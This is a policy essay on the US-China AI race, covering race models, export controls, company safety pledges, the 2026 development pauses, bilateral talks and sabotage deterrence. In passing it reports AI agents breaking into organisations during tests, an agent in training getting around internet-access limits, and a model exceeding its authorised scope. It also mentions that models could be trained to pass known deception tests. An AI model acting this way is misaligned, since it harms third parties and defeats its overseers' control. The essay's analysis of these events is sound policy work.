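Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, because an American president must also win elections and may prefer a quick success to a careful policy. A bigger problem with the argument for a barrier is that companies build the AI models, and several of the strongest competitors are American.

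The Armstrong model can include several rivals. The leader has to keep each of them from wanting to overtake, so its safety is the smallest ratio of lead to enmity. Suppose an American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company, whose enmity is 0.2, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one, whose enmity is 0.4. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.25. If a barrier increases the lead over the Chinese company to 0.3, the leader's safety is still 0.25. It stays there even if the Chinese company's enmity then doubles, because the ratio for that company is 0.375, still higher than the ratio for the American rival.

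In that case neither the barrier nor the rhetoric affects how careful the leader is. The barrier could matter if an American law made all American developers take the same precautions. The nearest American rival could then no longer overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions, and the size of the lead over China would determine how strict the law could be without the country losing first place. On this reasoning, a lead over China is more useful to a government willing to regulate its own companies than to the companies themselves.

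The models also end when somebody wins. In reality, the losers might still build their own systems, and one of those could cause the disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If there are many developers and no final winner, losing is less frightening and everyone has less reason to hurry. But the leader's caution then protects people only from the leader's own systems. Delaying a careless developer still helps for as long as the delay lasts, particularly if others use the time to find safety methods that the careless developer would be willing to copy.

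### When safety also makes AI better

Armstrong and colleagues assume that any gain in safety means an equal loss of speed. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, objected that AI systems may need some safety to be effective at all. The objection has some merit, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions, and training a model to do so is also part of making it safe. Other precautions do make a model less useful. For example, the filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

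A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that precautions up to some level, say 0.3, make a team's AI better, and only those beyond it slow the team down. No team would then go below 0.3, because its AI would be worse and more dangerous. Since the laggard won't go below 0.3, the leader can always take precautions of at least 0.3 plus its lead without being overtaken, however much the laggard hates losing.

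In the earlier example, the barrier lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.375. With a floor of 0.3, it raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6, even though enmity has doubled. With these numbers, the barrier improves safety once the floor is above 0.2. Work that makes safety cheaper or more useful to customers could therefore protect against a race without any agreement between the rivals. Nobody knows how high the floor is for the most dangerous systems, and it may be low for precautions that customers never notice, such as tests for whether a model deceives its developers.

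Supporters of racing also argue that faster progress helps safety research by giving researchers more capable models to study and use as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that more capable models are useful but replies that racing leaves researchers less time with each generation. Doubling the pace of development, for example, would halve that time. Companies in a race also have more reason to assign staff and chips to improving capabilities rather than safety. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Laws and public institutions have even more trouble keeping up, since better models do little to speed up legislation.

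The supporters' argument is strongest if safety research is held back mainly by the lack of better models. If researchers are mainly short of time, people or computing power, a faster race makes the shortage worse.

### When nobody knows the risk

In the Armstrong model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.5 knows it is accepting a 50% chance of disaster. Real developers don't know the odds, and those who underestimate them will compete more recklessly. If both teams believe every risk is 80% of its true size, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, this fairly small error halves the leader's safety level, from 0.5 to 0.25. The laggard finds cutting corners more attractive, so the leader has to cut more corners too to stay ahead.

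Rendall and colleagues warn that even developers who try to act responsibly may disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them deploys it is 41%. Once one developer has made that mistake, the caution of the other four does not help unless they can persuade or stop that developer.

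## Do governments and companies use a lead over rivals to make AI safer?

Supporters of the barrier argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix problems with its AI without falling behind. On this view, every month that export controls add to the American lead is one that American developers could use to make AI safer. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of whether they would.

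### The argument that a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early version of the argument in 2024. He expected automated AI research to compress many years of progress into one, leaving developers the least time to solve safety problems when those problems were hardest. He thought a two-year lead would give a country a margin to work on them, but a two-month lead would not. He also wanted laboratories to guard their secrets much better, because a rival could erase the lead at once by stealing the model weights.

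Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He had long supported chip controls to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, and he now added that democracies could use some of their lead to work on interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. He thought that well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years, and that this might be enough.

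By September 2026, Amodei thought the slowdown should begin. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

He attached a condition about China. A Chinese lead in AI, he wrote, would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He therefore asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). His fear comes from what he thinks the technology will do. In an interview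 with ChinaTalk, he compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field.

The strongest version of the argument is that a barrier holds back a less careful developer so that a careful one can slow down and stay first. If a careful developer slows down without a lead, a less careful one takes its place, and the world is no safer. The barrier helps only if the leader is the more careful of the two and its lead lasts longer than the pause.

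### Whether the lead is long enough

Abiri argues against the idea that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". His main objection is that AI abilities spread so fast that the country would permanently lose those rules in return for a lead that lasts only months.

He also argues that good rules can speed up innovation, and says environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Much of the research he cites on this point concerns environmental regulation, and it may not apply well to AI, where the main drawback of a rule may be a delayed release.

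"Permanent" is too strong, since a legislature can reject a rule one year and pass it the next, and legislatures often act after an accident. But some results of a missing rule would be permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. A government that has trained no inspectors also can't produce them in a week.

Abiri's criticism applies to politicians who drop rules to win, whereas Amodei wants both rules and chip controls. But the short lead is a problem for Amodei too. In the latest tests, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, so the lead is long enough for a pause of a few months but not for a slowdown of a year or two. If compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the barrier would have to cut China's compute to a fifth of its present level to add one year to the lead.

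A pause may shrink the lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers can't distil a model that nobody has released. If American companies held back their new models for three months, Chinese progress would probably slow a little as well, though nobody has measured by how much.

A very long lead would bring a different danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that some analysts expect superintelligence to help a state find its rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. A rival that believed this might be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the leader meant to use its lead to make AI safer.

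### What safety rules would cost

If safety rules barely slow AI development, a country can adopt them and keep its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would shift the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while the US has about ten times as much compute as China.

Suppose the rules used up 2% of American compute. The advantage would fall from 10 to 9.8, and the lead would shrink by

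(ln 10 − ln 9.8) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.013 years

or less than five days. The estimate fits rules that make companies spend money on tests and reports. It does not fit a rule that makes them wait, because a three-month review before each release would delay customers by three months. Most of the rules now under discussion are of the cheaper kind.

By comparison, halving China's compute adds about five months to the American lead. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead would therefore worry much more about chip sales than about safety rules. The Trump administration has done roughly the opposite by approving sales of H200 chips to China and opposing most new rules for American developers.

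### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have written down what they would do with a lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, is the most explicit.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company would pause if it reached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. The pledge did not depend on what anyone else did.

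The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to delay development in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
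- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A highly capable model here is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy contains no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries people most.

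This company rule applies the "lead buys time" argument, and it shows a weakness in the case for a barrier. The clause covers any competitor, so OpenAI, an American rival, could end the delay by catching up, however far behind Chinese developers were. City AM's headline was *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

Anthropic's defenders can say that the old promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, says Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it chose (Anthropic (2026)). By July it was promising to "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the two situations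 (Anthropic), but neither addition requires it to pause.

Other developers had made similar allowances earlier. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

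These clauses are reasonable for a single company, since its restraint may achieve little if nobody else shows any. But when all the companies have them, each company's caution depends on its estimate of what the others are doing, and companies can see little of each other's unreleased work. In his September plan, Amodei tries to address this by proposing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, and then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries. He says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

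### China as an argument against rules

American politicians have more often cited competition with China as a reason to avoid regulating AI than as a reason to use a lead for safety. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, describing the country as in a race with its adversaries for supremacy.

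Companies have helped make this case. Abiri quotes OpenAI, which warned the government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google, which claimed that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

The companies' own requests to go slower did not change the argument much. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. If the American lead at the time was too short to justify some caution, it is hard to see how long a lead would have to be.

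Anthropic has also used the China argument, though it supports regulation. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the machines that make them the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. Both arguments are about power. They are compatible with using a lead for safety, but a government could accept them and spend nothing on safety.

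### Who slowed down in 2026, and why

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work.

| 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
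|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks | The three break-ins |
| September | OpenAI paused other work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
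| November | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and put off training its next one by six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Each of the first four pauses followed an incident or a failed test. None of these pauses required a lead over China, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no large lead over each other.

Anthropic's November pause is the best candidate for a case in which a company chose to use its lead for safety. The company delayed the start of training from November to January and assigned technical staff to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no safety or security problem had prompted them.

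Anthropic may have had other reasons for the pause. It had started trading on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose on the news of the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that people in the AI safety community, once its closest allies, had been criticising the company more and more. OpenAI had already shelved a release, so Anthropic had less reason to fear falling behind its nearest rival. These circumstances probably made the pause easier, but they do not show that Amodei was insincere.

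Public pressure also preceded Amodei's September call. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views within about a week (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. He gave two other reasons, both of which predate it: the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

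Amodei's essay drew quick support from his competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but he expected research to continue at the same speed and thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases protects the public from misuse and gives distillers less to copy. But it does little about AI systems that speed up research inside the company, a large part of Amodei's concern. A company that only withheld releases could extend its lead while appearing to slow down.

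The lead over China may have made it easier for companies to pause. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the call to slow down was well timed partly because China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. That seems right for the pauses so far, which lasted a few weeks, much less than the lead of several months. Companies paused because of incidents and criticism, and the lead let them do so without much risk of losing it. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would pause for long enough to put the lead at risk.

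Critics doubt that Anthropic's position at the front makes AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, because job candidates and customers reward it for having them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's progress pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. A barrier cannot settle this dispute, because the companies that Anthropic pushes hardest are American.

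Amodei now wants legislation, which could bind all American developers. His November proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI is developed. Anthropic plans to publish its own framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

### What security policy has added to safety

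Treating AI as a security matter may have helped some safety measures survive in Washington. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute that Biden had created into CAISI and told it to examine national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute's testing continued under the new name.

Anthropic took the same approach in March 2025, when it asked the White House for both tighter chip controls and government security testing of American and foreign models. Jones (2025) points out in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that a testing requirement would not have changed much for Anthropic. Developers that tested less would have had to change more.

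Tests done for military reasons can also help guard against loss of control. A model's skill at breaking into networks matters whether a foreign officer directs the attack or the model starts it without instructions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But tests of skill do not measure what a model will do on its own, and governments worried about foreign armies have less reason to test for that.

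Better protection of model weights is another shared benefit. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers reach about level four on RAND's security scale once their models could help a well-funded team make new biological weapons or could automate AI research. The policy adds that companies bound by a credible common safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. So how much security a developer needs depends partly on whether its rivals have joined such a regime.

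Security also reduces openness. Until July 2026, all of Anthropic's staff with ordinary clearance could read its full risk reports. The company now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a redacted version, because some of the information is highly sensitive. That may be a sensible precaution against spies, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake in the company's reasoning. Security policy worked against safety more directly when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of its safeguards.

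### Review before release in China

China reviews AI services before the public can use them, even while it competes with the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services.

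A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test their own models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights.

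The review can delay a product's release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after receiving approval. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with American ones over the following years. This is some evidence that a country can review AI and still compete in it, although the gap might have narrowed faster with better chips or fewer rules.

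The Chinese review offers much less reassurance about catastrophic risks, because it mainly tests what a chatbot says. It also covers only services offered to the public in China and exempts research and development, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without any review. American developers have the same freedom under most current rules, which is why Amodei wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally.

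## Does the barrier help or hinder agreement between rivals?

American law can bind American developers, and chip controls can slow Chinese ones, but only an agreement between the two countries could commit both to the same precautions. Supporters of the barrier think it gives the United States something to bargain with and a way to check that China complies. Critics think it destroys the trust an agreement needs and drives China away from the American chips that would make compliance easier to check.

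### What Washington can bargain with

China wants American chips and chipmaking machines, so Washington could offer them, or promise not to add more controls, in return for safety commitments. The threat of new controls also gives Beijing a reason to keep talking. Garcia Herrero says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Chinese officials must "negotiate night and day" before the G20 summit in Miami.

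So far the United States has used this leverage for other things. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of the trade truce and allowed H200 sales in return for a 25% charge. The public terms of those deals contain no commitment on AI safety.

Theory and history give little support to the argument that a country that is behind has more reason to bargain because a limit on both sides would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap makes the trailing country less willing to pause. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed an international authority for atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when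 their arsenals were roughly equal.

### Counting chips to check a promise

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without letting outsiders test it first. A developer that wanted to break the limit in secret would need

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps a third of that in training. About 350,000 of them would reach the limit in 100 days. A developer with 20,000 hidden H100s would need almost five years. Inspectors could therefore miss a fair number of chips without making the agreement worthless, as long as they knew where the large clusters were.

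The margin would shrink as methods improved. If the computing power needed for the same result fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after two years the hidden chips could match the 10²⁷-operation model in about six months. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the large clusters were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory and that developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat part of the run to see whether it produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Export licences already provide part of that record, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would add to it.

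Such a scheme would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so most inspections would take place in American data centres. Washington has shown little interest in letting Chinese officials into them, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept inspections only in China.

### How the barrier gets in the way

The American government has said it wants the largest possible lead over China in advanced chips. When the same government proposes limits on dangerous AI, Chinese officials can easily suspect that the limits are another way of holding China back. The two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese delegation used the meeting partly to complain about American restrictions. No second round followed under Biden. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said the two sides should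 use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

Researchers also have fewer official ways to work together. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. Private contacts have continued. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao attended a meeting of scientists on AI safety in Shanghai in July 2025. Such meetings can produce ideas for governments to adopt, but the scientists cannot commit their countries to anything.

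The controls also make chips harder to count. The owner of a smuggled chip is already hiding it from American officials and would probably hide it from inspectors. Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, and American export records do not cover its chips. Inspectors could still count Huawei's output, because a handful of Chinese factories make the processors and memory, but they would need Beijing's permission. Washington could learn a good deal from its own licensing system while China depended on Nvidia, but verification depends more on China's consent as Chinese chips replace American ones.

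### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet issued after Xi's visit to Washington in September, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes both items but calls the technology AI. It also says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

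A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even if the two sides agreed on nothing else. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company during a test. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the American government was responsible. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation if they believed it.

By mid-November the AI incident channel between the United States and China was not yet working, and the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to people familiar with the talks (HeadTopics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, had said on 10 November that they would cover rapid warnings, human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China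 Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). But the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, Global Times reports. Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the same official was negotiating with China on AI safety and helping to restrict its access to chips.

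The leaders met anyway and talked about AI safety. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention the incident channel. CNA reports that Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety.

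Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account does not mention military systems, as the Czech site volny.centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the same article. Bessent's version would cover many more operations, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The word "involved" covers both a commander who approves each strike and one who approves a list of 500 targets chosen by software.

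China has so far responded to the chip rule with restraint. It extended its suspension of the minerals ban a few days after the summit. On 30 November it introduced export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, citing national security, and applied them to all countries. The next day the commerce ministry complained again that the limits on remote access were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

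The new controls evidently did not stop the two leaders from talking about safety, but they may have made working-level talks harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Beijing sees a fight inside the American government and does not know whom to talk to. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects the MATCH Act to be a "pretty big red line" for China. If Congress passes the act, it will be a harder test for the incident channel than the November rule.

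### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts think rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose that states threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other.

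*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trying to build a superintelligence to dominate the others endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, first with covert operations that spoil a training run and eventually with physical attacks on data centres. If every state knows this, none should make the attempt. The paper argues that this threat already exists and that governments should make it more predictable by telling each other how they would respond to particular provocations, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

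Deterrence does not work well against terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues also propose controls to keep chips and model weights away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium. Beijing has its own reasons to keep such technology from terrorists, so it could support this kind of control more easily than one aimed at China. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more chips at home, because it depends on Taiwan for them.

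The American controls on China fit this scheme less comfortably. A state with far fewer chips has more reason to fear that its rival will soon dominate it. A simple calculation shows the problem. A state gains from sabotage when

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance or disaster, s is the chance that sabotage would stop it, L is the loss to the state if it succeeds, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 10, the state should attack once q passes 0.2. Deterrence works only if the other side knows roughly where that point is and stops short of it. A barrier that makes a breakthrough by the leader more likely pushes q towards the threshold.

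The two sides may also estimate q differently. An American company might put it at 5% for a training run that Chinese intelligence puts at 30%, and an attack would then surprise the company. A dangerous training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it looks much like any other run from outside. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage would not work as nuclear deterrence does, because rivals would find AI progress too hard to see and sabotage too uncertain.

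Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet worm, which journalists traced to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can back up its model weights and move a training run to another site. Destroying enough data centres to stop a large American company for years would mean an attack on American soil, which a president would be unlikely to treat as a limited measure. Records of chip locations would help inspectors verify an agreement, but they would also give an attacker a list of targets, so governments would have to decide who could see them.

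The proposal's defenders can fairly reply that states might try sabotage regardless of what scholars recommend. In that case, clear warnings and remote data centres would be useful precautions even if deterrence failed.

### Preventive attack and Taiwan

States have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq then expanded its weapons programme in secret, so the attack may have made the danger worse.

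Rendall and colleagues think AI could make war more likely, partly because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments might each believe they were ahead and expect to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, because the other side would find countermeasures. If he is right, the most frightening reason for a preventive attack is mistaken, although leaders might still act on it.

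These risks extend to Taiwan because Nvidia, which makes far more AI computing power than Huawei, depends on TSMC's factories and packaging plants there. If a blockade stopped TSMC, China would probably make more new AI chips than American companies could buy while it lasted. American companies would still have the chips they already own, but a government convinced that AI will decide who holds power might see the advantage in new chips as a reason to act.

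Some analysts argue that the controls have weakened one of Beijing's reasons not to attack Taiwan. Chinese companies once relied on TSMC for their best processors and would have lost them in a war, but they have less to lose now that Washington has stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for them. This argument is easy to overstate, because China still needs many ordinary chips from Taiwan, a war would wreck much of its trade, and its claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. There is no good public evidence that AI has changed Beijing's plans.

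Disputes over Taiwan can also halt talks without a war. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to the island. An AI incident channel would be most useful in a crisis over Taiwan, which is when China would be most tempted to stop answering.

### Arms control under an embargo

The Cold War shows that rivals can refuse to trade sensitive technology and still agree on weapons. While the West's CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc was in force, the two sides banned most nuclear tests in 1963, limited their missiles in 1972 and kept negotiating through several quarrels about trade. In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold milling machines to Moscow. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their land-based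 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

The 1987 treaty also offers a model for checking chip production. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Advanced chip factories are few and large, so inspectors could watch them in a similar way. Finished chips would be harder to inspect than missiles, which have no civilian use, because the same chip can run a shopping service or train a dangerous model.

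The incident channel has a Cold War precedent too. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from Khrushchev. The crisis frightened both governments, and they set up a direct line the next year. No AI accident has yet had that effect on Washington and Beijing.

The embargo was also less of an obstacle then. The two sides negotiated about missiles, which the Soviet Union built itself, while the West withheld computers and machine tools. Today Washington withholds chips, which inspectors would also need to count, so it is harder to keep export controls separate from negotiations.

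### What rivals can share

The United States and China have shared safety know-how before. In the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with Chinese ones on tracking nuclear material to detect theft. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated the methods at an institute in Beijing. The exchanges ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

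Rivals could cooperate on nuclear security because a better lock on a uranium store does not make a bomb more powerful. AI safety is harder to separate from capability, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about AI and have commercial secrets to protect.

In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They thought verification methods and common protocols were among the more suitable. The table applies the same question to several areas.

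| Area | What the two sides could exchange | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What a model did and which systems it reached | Weaknesses in the developer's security |
| Tests for loss of control | Ways to find out whether a model deceives its testers | Little, though a developer could train its model to pass known tests |
| Tests for weapons skills | How to score a model and which scores should stop a release | A lot, if the questions contain dangerous knowledge |
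| Verification tools | Designs for location checks and inspection software | Little, if the tools reveal only what the inspectors need |
| Training models to follow instructions | The training methods | A lot, because the methods also make models more useful |

HeadTopics reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, which they could do without revealing how to build them. Some of this exchange needs no treaty. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already publish accounts of how they test Chinese models, and Chinese developers can read them. A Chinese institute could likewise publish its tests of American models.
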